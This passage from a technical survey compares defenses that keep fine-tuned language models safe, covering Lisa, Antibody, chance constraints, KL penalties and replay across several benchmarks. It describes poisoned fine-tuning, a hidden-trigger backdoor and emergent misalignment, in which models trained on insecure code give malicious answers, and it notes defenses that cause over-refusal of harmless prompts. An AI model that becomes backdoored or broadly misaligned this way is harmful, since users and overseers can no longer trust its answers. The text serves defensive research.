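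Alssum and colleagues also tested the models on harmless prompts that look dangerous, which neither score in the table covers. The models with low ASR refused more of these prompts. After poisoned training on code, Lisa's model refused 23.5% of them, DER's 16.1% and SFT's 0.9%. Lisa needed little safety data, though. With 50 safety examples instead of 250, its ASR on GSM8K rose only from 1.8 to 3.1.

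### Limiting how many safety examples get worse

Lisa and replay train on the average loss over the safety examples, which can stay low even when the model fails severely on a few of them. For example, if fine-tuning leaves 98 of 100 safe answers as likely as before but raises the loss on the other two by 5 each, the average rises by only 0.1. The model is then about 150 times less likely to give each of those two answers.

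Entesari and Fazlyab therefore limit the fraction of safety examples that get noticeably worse, which is known as a chance constraint. If $\Delta_i$ is the rise in loss on safety example $i$ since alignment, they require

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\{\Delta_i > \tau\} \le \alpha$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. With the paper's settings of $\tau = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, the loss may rise by more than 0.1 on at most 5% of the examples.

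A count gives gradient descent nothing to follow, so they replace it with a ramp that is never smaller:

$$g(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max\big(1 + \beta(\Delta_i - \tau),\, 0\big) - \alpha \le 0$$

Any model that satisfies this inequality also satisfies the original bound. At each step they choose the direction closest to the ordinary one, $-\nabla h$, that keeps $g$ under control. The solution has a closed form:

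$$d = -\nabla h - \lambda\,\nabla g, \qquad \lambda = \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{\kappa\, g - \nabla g^\top \nabla h}{\|\nabla g\|^2}\right)$$

When the ordinary step is already acceptable, $\lambda$ is zero and training is the same as SFT. When $g = 0$, the correction is the same projection as A-GEM's, with $\nabla g$ in place of the safety gradient. The term $\kappa g$ pushes the model back toward safety once it has broken the limit, which A-GEM does not do.

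The steepness $\beta$ is 10 in the main experiments, where the ramp simplifies to $\max(10\Delta_i, 0)$. The constraint then limits the average rise in loss to 0.005, counting improved examples as zero. So in practice this method also controls an average, though the limit is much stricter than the 5% bound suggests. Improvements on some examples can't offset damage to others, and a badly degraded example gets no more weight in the gradient than a slightly degraded one.

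Entesari and Fazlyab tested the method on files of 1,000 examples, half of them harmful. Each cell gives HS and then FA. For the defenses, these are averages over three seeds. SafeLoRA is a repair method that projects the finished LoRA update onto directions associated with safety training.

| Model and task | Aligned | SFT | Lisa | SafeLoRA | Chance constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B, SST-2 | 35.0 / 94.0 | 54.6 / 97.3 | 48.9 / 96.8 | 36.3 / 95.2 | 34.0 / 95.7 |
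| Qwen-3.5-4B, AG News | 35.0 / 89.0 | 54.5 / 89.0 | 51.0 / 90.0 | 35.8 / 89.8 | 34.0 / 92.7 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B, GSM8K | 35.0 / 17.0 | 63.7 / 63.3 | 53.2 / 29.0 | 35.8 / 13.5 | 36.0 / 26.7 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B, SST-2 | 54.6 / 98.0 | 67.0 / 98.0 | 61.2 / 96.3 | 53.1 / 96.7 | 53.9 / 95.7 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B, AG News | 54.6 / 85.5 | 67.2 / 90.3 | 61.0 / 90.5 | 50.9 / 88.5 | 53.6 / 90.2 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B, GSM8K | 54.6 / 25.0 | 68.1 / 30.0 | 62.2 / 51.7 | 50.1 / 25.8 | 54.8 / 32.5 |
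| Llama-3.1-8B, SST-2 | 78.6 / 83.0 | 91.0 / 99.5 | 88.7 / 99.8 | 79.4 / 87.8 | 77.6 / 98.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AG News | 78.6 / 85.0 | 91.5 / 98.0 | 89.9 / 92.5 | 79.0 / 91.0 | 78.5 / 92.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 78.6 / 17.5 | 89.4 / 35.5 | 84.8 / 42.7 | 77.8 / 17.3 | 79.4 / 26.8 |

The chance constraint kept HS within about a point of the aligned model's in all nine cases. Lisa lowered HS by 1.6 to 10.5 points compared with SFT in every case, but HS stayed well above the aligned model's.

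However, Entesari and Fazlyab ran Lisa with $\rho = 0.01$, a setting that did no better than no penalty in Huang and colleagues' own sweep. The Lisa column is therefore closer to a test of alternation alone, over runs of only about two cycles.

Keeping HS at the aligned level lowered accuracy on GSM8K, the harder task. With Qwen-3.5-4B, the chance constraint reached 26.7% accuracy, compared with 63.3% for SFT. Entesari and Fazlyab argue that the fair comparison is with other methods that keep HS at the aligned level. Among those, their method was the most accurate on GSM8K for every model. The chance constraint roughly doubles the time per training step.

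The method preserves its reference model whether or not that model is safe. Entesari and Fazlyab's safety training on BeaverTails raised Qwen-3.5-9B's HS from 43.4 to 54.6, so the constraint preserved a model less safe than the one they had downloaded.

### Weighting examples by how refusable they look

*Antibody* tries to ignore the harmful examples. For each example in a batch, it compares the probability of the customer's answer $y$ with that of a stock refusal $y_r$, such as "I cannot fulfill your request":

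$$r_i = \log\frac{\pi_w(y_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_w(y_r \mid x_i)}, \qquad \text{weight}_i = \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_j e^{r_j}}$$

Here $\pi_w(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. An aligned model should assign a high probability to a refusal after a harmful prompt, so harmful examples get low scores. A score 5 points lower makes the weight about 150 times smaller. The weights change during training, and harmless examples gain weight as the model learns the task.

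Antibody also changes the safety training done before fine-tuning. It uses harmful answers to find regions where a small change in weights would make such answers much more likely, and it flattens those regions. This shrinks the gradients that harmful examples produce during fine-tuning. Antibody also trains the model to keep refusing after a simulated training step on harmful data.

The main tests used Llama-2-7B with 1,000 examples (700 for AlpacaEval) and *p* = 0.2. Booster, a defense that acts only during safety training, also simulates harmful steps and trains the model so that they have little effect. Each table cell lists HS first, then FA.

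| Method | SST-2 | AG News | GSM8K | AlpacaEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 36.3 / 92.7 | 34.6 / 85.4 | 23.9 / 10.9 | 39.5 / 61.4 | 33.6 / 62.6 |
| Lisa | 22.9 / 92.5 | 20.9 / 84.5 | 5.9 / 9.2 | 11.4 / 57.6 | 15.3 / 61.0 |
| Booster | 14.3 / 92.6 | 15.9 / 86.7 | 9.1 / 16.3 | 36.9 / 65.2 | 19.0 / 65.2 |
| Antibody | 1.5 / 93.6 | 1.2 / 87.3 | 1.2 / 15.1 | 24.2 / 58.1 | 7.0 / 63.5 |

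Antibody nearly eliminated flagged answers on three tasks, but on AlpacaEval's open-ended requests Lisa's HS was less than half Antibody's. One possible reason is that Antibody's score uses the probability of the whole answer, which falls as answers get longer, so long harmless answers could score as low as harmful ones. The AlpacaEval run also lasted 100 passes instead of 20, and the result comes from a single seed.

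An ablation on GSM8K added Antibody's parts one at a time. Flattening alone lowered HS from 23.94 to 13.02, adding the example weights lowered it to 4.44, and adding the refusal training lowered it to 1.24. The weights therefore account for 8.6 of the 22.7 points, and flattening and refusal training, which both change safety training, account for the rest. This split depends on the order in which the parts were added, and no test applied the weights to an ordinarily aligned model. Adding the weights to flattening also lowered accuracy from 16.00% to 13.83%.

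Lisa gets a fairer test when it also starts from a hardened model. When *Antibody* combined Booster's safety training with Lisa's fine-tuning, average HS on the first three tasks was 1.84, against 1.32 for Antibody. Antibody was also more accurate, at 65.2% against 62.6%. On Gemma-2-9B, the combination was safer, with an HS of 2.72 against Antibody's 4.71. Most of Antibody's lead over Lisa in the main table therefore probably comes from better safety training.

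### Restricting the direction of change

*AsFT* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the base model's weights from the aligned model's to get an alignment direction, then penalizes the part of each update that lies outside this direction. The method requires both sets of weights but no safety data.

AsFT was compared with SFT and two variants of Lisa on Llama-2-7B-Chat, which Meta had already trained for safety. One variant of Lisa apparently starts from the base model and the other from the chat model. At *p* = 0.1, average HS over four tasks was 35.5 for SFT, 28.8 for Lisa from the base model, 10.8 for Lisa from the chat model and 6.9 for AsFT. AsFT also had the highest average accuracy, 65.6%.

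GuardSpace (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*) goes further by keeping each layer's output on a set of harmful prompts the same however training goes. It runs the prompts through the aligned model, records the inputs to each layer, and freezes the parts of the weights that respond most strongly to those inputs. A fixed projection then cancels the effect of the trainable parts on the recorded inputs. The guarantee covers only the recorded prompts, and protection on other prompts depends on how well the recorded ones represent them. HS on GSM8K was 24.8 with 120 prompts and about 4 to 6 with more than 220.

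On GSM8K at *p* = 0.1, GuardSpace had an HS of 3.6 and an accuracy of 28.0%. Lisa had an HS of 16.0 and an accuracy of 19.4% starting from the chat model, and an HS of 35.2 and an accuracy of 24.0% starting from the base model. Removing the projection raised GuardSpace's HS to 52.0.

These tests also bear on whether Lisa can preserve a commercial developer's safety training. Lisa clearly helped against poisoned data, where SFT's HS on GSM8K was 56.0. But on clean GSM8K data, Zhang and colleagues report a higher HS for Lisa from the chat model (14.4) than for SFT (8.8). Lisa's safety examples may have been worse than the training Meta had already given the model.

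### Why scores do not carry over between papers

Four sets of experiments measured Lisa on GSM8K with a version of Llama-2-7B:

| | Lisa paper | Continual-learning tests | Antibody tests | AsFT tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training | BeaverTails | WildJailbreak | BeaverTails | Meta's own |
| User examples | 5,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmful ratio | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Passes over the data | 50 | 3 | 20 | 10 |
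| SFT, HS or ASR | 52.3 | 76.7 | 23.9 | 56.0 |
| Lisa, HS or ASR | 36.8 | 1.8 | 5.9 | 16.0 |

The gap between 36.8 and 5.9 is not a good measure of Lisa, because the baselines differed. The aligned model in the Lisa paper started at about 34, while in the *Antibody* tests even SFT scored only 2.05 on clean data. Lisa finished within a few points of the baseline in both. HS also depends on the number of examples. With the harmful ratio fixed at 0.2, Booster's HS rose from 1.6 with 500 examples to 44.5 with 2,500. *Antibody* also found overlaps between safety, attack and test examples in datasets that earlier papers had used, so its tests kept the three separate.

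The defenses' rankings, as well as their scores, vary between papers. On Qwen-2-7B, *Antibody* reports an average HS of 3.2 for Booster and 12.5 for Lisa. On Qwen-3.5-4B with half the fine-tuning data harmful, Entesari and Fazlyab found Booster worse than no defense on all three tasks. SafeLoRA stayed near the aligned model's HS in their tests, but Alssum and colleagues measured an ASR of 72.4 for it on SST-2. AsFT's own paper reports 26.0% accuracy on GSM8K, compared with 23.8% for SFT. Entesari and Fazlyab measured 13.8% for AsFT, below the aligned model's accuracy before fine-tuning. Antibody's HS on GSM8K was 0.6 with Qwen-2-7B in its own paper and 51.9 with Qwen-3.5-4B in theirs. The models and harmful ratios differ, so these are not failed replications, but they show that a ranking from one setup predicts little about the ranking in another.

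Nearly all these comparisons come from researchers promoting a rival method, who have more reason to tune their own method than Lisa. The scores that Zhang and colleagues give for Lisa and other earlier defenses match those of Yang and colleagues to the last digit on all three shared tasks, so Zhang and colleagues probably reused the scores instead of measuring them independently. Yang and colleagues also report one of these scores inconsistently, giving Lisa from the base model an HS of 27.2 on AG News in one table and 17.2 in another.

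*SafeTuneBed* introduces a toolkit for testing defenses and reports that over 60% of 24 recent defenses had been evaluated on a combination of datasets that no other defense used. The toolkit fixes seven customer tasks, their sizes and three harmful ratios (0, 5% and 30%), and includes Lisa, Vaccine and SafeLoRA. To measure safety, GPT-4o-mini grades answers from one to five, and a separate score counts every answer without a refusal phrase as a successful attack. The toolkit measures usefulness with two general tests, one of knowledge and one of conversation, which can show damage to the model's broader abilities but not whether it learned the customer's task.

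## Drift penalties tested on other harms and on harmless tasks

In the attacks described so far, the customer's file contains openly harmful answers, and researchers check whether the fine-tuned model answers other harmful requests. Fine-tuning can also do damage that is harder to predict from the file. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on deliberately insecure code, and the model then gave malicious answers to unrelated prompts (recounted in Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2026). *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes this effect, called emergent misalignment, from the loss of refusals because the bad behavior spreads far beyond the subject of the training data. An alignment dataset of dangerous prompts and refusals covers little of that behavior, so a provider might prefer a drift penalty, which keeps the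 model near its aligned version in general and needs no safety data.

### Three penalties that need no safety data

A KL penalty acts on output probabilities. The name refers to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and has nothing to do with the KL condition in Lisa's convergence proof. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, use a loss of this form:

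$$h(w) + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(w, w_{\text{align}}), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P, Q) = \sum_v P(v)\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

As before, $h(w)$ is the loss on the user's data, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. At each position in the user's example answers, the current model and the aligned model both assign a probability to every possible next token $v$. The divergence is zero only if all these probabilities match. With LoRA, the provider can get the aligned model's probabilities by switching off the added matrices and running the same text again, so it doesn't need to store a second model.

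LDIFS, an older method named for "$\ell_2$ distance in feature space", compares the models' internal features instead:

$$h(w) + \lambda\,\|x_w - x_{\text{align}}\|^2$$

The vector $x$ joins the model's activations at every fifth layer and every token position. LwF, from the continual-learning tests, does the same with only the last hidden state.

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) constrain some output tokens much more than others, because they found that the first few tokens largely decide whether a model refuses. When they made the base version of Llama-2-7B begin its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. When they gave the safety-trained version the first ten tokens of a harmful answer, it completed the answer 51.5% of the time. Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples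 changed the probabilities of the first tokens most, and six training steps raised the attack success rate (ASR) from 1.5% to 87.9%.

Their loss replaces the ordinary one. Let $r_t$ be the log of the ratio between the current model's probability for the customer's token at position $t$ and the aligned model's probability for it:

$$-\sum_t \frac{2}{\beta_t}\,\log \sigma(\beta_t\, r_t), \qquad r_t = \log\frac{\pi_w(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{align}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

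Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Each token's gradient is the ordinary gradient multiplied by $2\sigma(-\beta_t r_t)$. This factor is 1 at the start, when the two models are identical, and shrinks as fine-tuning makes the customer's token more likely. Qi and colleagues set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second to fifth, and 0.1 for the rest. Once a token has become ten times more likely, its gradient falls to 48% of its ordinary size at the first position, 2% at the next four, and 89% at later positions. The model can therefore learn the body of the customer's answers almost freely but can hardly change how answers begin.

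In 2024 a drift penalty worked well against three attacks on Llama-2-7B-Chat. After training on 100 harmful examples, the attack success rate (ASR) was 4.6% with the penalty, compared with 88.9% for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) without it. When the model was trained to describe itself as absolutely obedient, ASR was 8.1% compared with 79.5%. When it was trained to give harmful answers in response to a hidden trigger phrase, ASR was 10.9% compared with 90.9%. On harmless data, the penalty lowered the dialogue summarization score by 1.6 points and GSM8K accuracy by 4.3 points, from 41.7% to 37.4%. With Google's Gemma model, it lowered neither score.

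### Constraining safety tokens throughout the answer

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, retested this loss on Qwen2.5-7B with 5,000 examples and *p* = 0.1, and it did much worse. GSM8K accuracy was 55.95%, against 81.65% for SFT and 56.56% before any fine-tuning, so fine-tuning had not improved the model's accuracy. ASR on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, was still 80%. The model made three passes over data that included 500 harmful examples, so it trained on harmful answers for much longer than in the 2024 tests.

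PACT applies a KL penalty to only 50 tokens, at every position in the customer's answers. To choose them, it compares the aligned model with its base version on safe answers to harmful prompts and selects the tokens whose average probability safety training raised most, such as "cannot", "but" and "provide". PACT reached 80.89% accuracy on GSM8K with an attack success rate of 29.5%.

An ablation on AG News suggests that the choice of tokens matters less than the paper's title implies. HarmBench ASR was 73.0% with a KL penalty on the whole vocabulary, 69.0% when the penalty was restricted to the safety tokens, and 51.5% when those tokens were also weighted by importance. The largest improvement, to 10.5%, came from changing the reference. PACT blends in the aligned model's predictions given the answer so far but not the prompt. The reason is related to the ten-token experiment of Qi and colleagues.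 In a harmful training example, the aligned model's input also includes the harmful answer up to the current position, so the model may continue that answer instead of refusing. An ordinary KL penalty then holds the customer's model close to a reference that no longer refuses.

### Emergent misalignment with and without a penalty

Kaczér and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on four datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. One contains insecure code, and the others contain subtly harmful answers to innocent legal, medical and security questions. Each run used LoRA and made one pass over 5,400 examples.

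They scored three things separately. For broad misalignment, the models answered eight open-ended questions in three formats each, and GPT-4o-mini rated every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if its alignment is below 30 and its coherence above 50, and as incoherent if its coherence is below 50. For narrow learning, they applied the same test to 30 held-out questions from the training subject. Here they count a high rate of misaligned answers as success, because the score measures how much a defense interferes with learning the training data, even though no provider would want to sell bad legal advice.

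Besides KL and LDIFS, the experiments included replay with 5% extra data and two methods that push the model toward bad behavior during training, so that the weights change less to produce it. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction to be evil. The persona vector method adds a direction associated with evil answers to the model's internal activations. Both the instruction and the vector are removed when the finished model is used. Each table cell gives broad misalignment and then narrow learning for the 7B model, in percent, except in the last column, which gives the percentage of incoherent answers to the open-ended questions, averaged over the four datasets.

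| Method | Code | Legal | Medical | Security | Incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 4.01 / 51.60 | 25.29 / 22.73 | 19.75 / 51.73 | 26.25 / 16.83 | 18.1 |
| KL | 0.38 / 25.69 | 2.21 / 8.73 | 1.58 / 35.77 | 2.04 / 6.57 | 1.3 |
| LDIFS | 3.64 / 52.98 | 26.75 / 22.03 | 20.21 / 51.27 | 24.42 / 17.70 | 17.8 |
| Persona vector | 0.08 / 51.28 | 1.00 / 3.93 | 0.17 / 29.67 | 1.75 / 6.17 | 4.1 |
| Inoculation prompt | 1.92 / 53.17 | 16.46 / 18.07 | 9.75 / 52.47 | 17.88 / 14.67 | 14.0 |
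| Replay, random data | 0.58 / 51.69 | 2.33 / 21.20 | 4.42 / 52.00 | 1.38 / 17.23 | 18.5 |
| Replay, selected data | 0.30 / 52.80 | 0.79 / 21.73 | 1.48 / 52.35 | 1.26 / 18.23 | 13.4 |

The KL penalty removed over 90% of the broad misalignment on every dataset, but it also cut narrow learning by 31% to 62%. LDIFS didn't reduce the misalignment. Its scores barely changed as Kaczér and colleagues raised $\lambda$ from 0.01 to 1, and it didn't slow learning either, so the penalty was probably too weak at every strength they tried. The results don't show whether a stronger one would work.

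Replay removed most of the broad misalignment and left narrow learning intact. The replayed examples are helpful answers to harmless requests, not refusals, and come from WildGuardMix, a general instruction dataset.

The selected version chooses among those examples by perplexity gap. Perplexity measures how surprising a model finds a text, and it rises with the average loss per token. Kaczér and colleagues first trained misaligned models on the other three subjects, so that the defense never saw the customer's kind of data. For each candidate answer $d$, they computed the loss $L_{\text{align}}$ under the aligned model and the average loss $\bar L_{\text{mis}}$ under the misaligned ones:

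$$s_d = \frac{\bar L_{\text{mis}}(d) - L_{\text{align}}(d)}{L_{\text{align}}(d) + \varepsilon}$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps answers with a very low loss from dominating the ranking. A high score means the answer is likely from an aligned model but unlikely from a misaligned one, so training on it directly counteracts the shift. Many of the top answers were refusals, and training on them made the model less coherent on general questions, so the final version filters them out by keyword.

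On the 32B model, the advantage of selected examples over random ones almost disappeared with 5% extra data. Broad misalignment averaged 4.5% with selected examples and 5.2% with random ones, compared with 30.3% for SFT and 2.8% for KL. With 50% extra data, the rates were 0.3% with selected examples and 1.0% with random ones. Replaying the aligned model's own answers to random prompts also kept the 32B model almost fully coherent.

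All of these scores come from single runs. The KL result on legal data is 2.21% in the main table and 2.96% in the paper's tuning table at the same setting, so differences of about one percentage point mean little. Answer length can also distort the measure. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost at once, but that differences in answer length largely explained the effect. When Kaczér and colleagues rescored some answers with GPT-4o, the scores changed but the methods ranked in the same order.

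### What closeness costs

A KL penalty on the customer's own data resists every change in the model's answers, harmful or not. Kaczér and colleagues tested this with a task in which the model simplifies arithmetic expressions after the operators have swapped meanings, so that + might mean multiplication. In three versions with redefined operators, SFT reached 30% to 38% accuracy, while the model trained with KL scored 0% to 1%, no better than before training. With the usual meanings, KL did better than SFT (48.2% against 37.0%).

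Results were more encouraging on a realistic task, reading comprehension in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. Before fine-tuning, the model answered none of the questions correctly. SFT raised the score to 41.60%, and KL raised it to 44.55%. So KL doesn't block all new learning, and the problem may be limited to tasks that contradict what the model already does.

Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers instead of having it copy examples, raised a 3B model's accuracy on GSM8K from 66.33% to 90.66%, averaged over three runs. Adding a KL penalty of 0.1 lowered the result by 3 points, and a penalty of 1.0 left accuracy at 61.3%, below the model's original accuracy. The persona vector in its standard setting lowered accuracy further, to 38.33%. Replay did not reduce the gain from training.

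Weakening the penalty helps only on some datasets. On the code dataset, a $\lambda$ of 0.03 cut broad misalignment from 4.01% to 0.54% and left narrow learning at 50.23%, almost the same as SFT. On the legal data, the same setting left broad misalignment at 18.38%, and a penalty strong enough to remove it also removed most of the narrow learning. Harmful legal advice is already close to the behavior that the open-ended test questions measure, unlike insecure code, which has little in common with those questions.

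*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) found a similar trade-off when a model picked up malicious behavior from another model's outputs. Raising the KL strength to 5 lowered the misaligned rate from 29.55% to 3.57%, but task accuracy fell by 12.3 points. Penalizing only drift along a direction linked to the malicious trait brought the rate to 6.45% with no loss of accuracy.

The protection may also be short-lived. According to Kaczér and colleagues, Soligo and colleagues (2026) found that a KL penalty suppressed emergent misalignment, but that the misalignment returned after a little more training without the penalty. A provider would have to apply the penalty in every later run. Soligo and colleagues also found that becoming broadly misaligned takes a smaller change in the weights than becoming misaligned on one subject. If so, a penalty on weight distance, such as Lisa's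 proximal term, could favor broad misalignment, though Kaczér and colleagues did not test Lisa.

### Staying close to a flawed model

Even with harmless data, the quality of the aligned model matters a lot. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on three harmless tasks in turn: code completion, German summarization and science questions. They separated two ingredients of replay, training on supplied safe answers, as ordinary replay does, and only matching the aligned model's stored logits, as DER does. Every replay run used the same 350 harmful prompts with refusals and 150 harmless prompts that look dangerous, with helpful answers.

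Each cell below gives the HarmBench ASR, then the share of XSTest's harmless but dangerous-looking prompts that the model refused. Scores are averages over three task orders.

| Training | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 52.1 / 4.8 | 5.8 / 4.8 |
| SFT | 69.6 / 2.8 | 38.3 / 3.5 |
| Supplied answers | 1.0 / 28.0 | 1.2 / 24.9 |
| Matched logits | 46.7 / 7.9 | 4.9 / 4.5 |
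| Both | 7.1 / 17.3 | 1.4 / 10.5 |

Like the chance constraint, matching logits preserved the original model's behavior, whether or not it was safe. Llama's ASR was therefore low, but Mistral complied with half of the harmful requests both before and after fine-tuning. Supplied answers made both models much safer than they were before fine-tuning, but also made them refuse many harmless requests. Mistral's refusals on a harder set of harmless prompts rose from 13.0% to 66.4%. Scores on the three tasks were similar under all methods. Raising the share of harmless examples in the replayed data to half lowered Mistral's refusals on the harder set by 11 to 15 points and raised ASR by 1 to 6 points.

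These results qualify Alssum and colleagues' high ranking of DER, which depends on starting from a model worth preserving. Task order also matters. After SFT on all three tasks, Llama's ASR ranged from 19.6% to 52.1% across six task orders and was highest when science questions came last.

### Gentler training

Some of the damage from harmless data may come from poorly chosen optimizer settings. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly, a set of harmless instructions, and measured an ASR of 15.96%. Tuning the learning rate, the batch size and the number of batches per update lowered it to 4.62%, while a general usefulness score rose from 4.46 to 4.89 out of 10. On Alpaca, another harmless dataset, ASR fell from 18.46% to 8.08% with a small loss of usefulness. Kim and colleagues suggest that large steps move the weights out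 of a region where the model still refuses. As they added more random noise to the weights, refusals disappeared well before usefulness did.

They also propose keeping a running average of the weights during training:

$$\bar w_t = \eta\,\bar w_{t-1} + (1-\eta)\,w_t$$

The average starts at the aligned model, and $\eta$ sets how slowly it moves. Averaging needs no safety data, and it lowered ASR on Dolly to 2.70% with a usefulness score of 4.33. An L2 penalty on the weights barely helped, leaving ASR at 14.42%. The formula doesn't explain the drop to 2.70%. According to their ablation, Kim and colleagues used $\eta = 0.25$, at which the aligned model's share of the average falls below one millionth after ten steps. On prompts written to get around refusals, the averaged model still gave unsafe answers 37.25% of the time, compared with 57.50% for SFT.

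Huang and colleagues trained Lisa and its baselines at half of Kim and colleagues' default learning rate, so Lisa's lead probably isn't due to training SFT at too high a rate. Kaczér and colleagues used a rate ten times that of the Lisa experiments, which may have made their undefended models worse than necessary. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that stopping early avoids emergent misalignment completely in most cases and keeps over 90% of task performance. Medical advice was an exception, because the models became misaligned as they learned the task. But *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026), which tracks several kinds of change during ordinary fine-tuning, reports that much of the drift can already have happened by the time a model has learned its task.

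### Use in commercial services

Qi and colleagues recommended in 2024 that companies with fine-tuning services consider a loss like theirs. Kaczér and colleagues make a similar case for replay with selected data, which adds about 5% to the computation for each job. The candidate data must also be scored once, which they estimate takes 0.7 GPU-hours, compared with 80 for a hundred fine-tuning jobs. Neither paper names a provider that uses such a method. The safeguards that Microsoft describes for Azure apply before and after training, not during it. A provider considering a KL penalty would have to choose its strength without knowing whether the next customer's task resembles Faroese reading comprehension or arithmetic with redefined operators.
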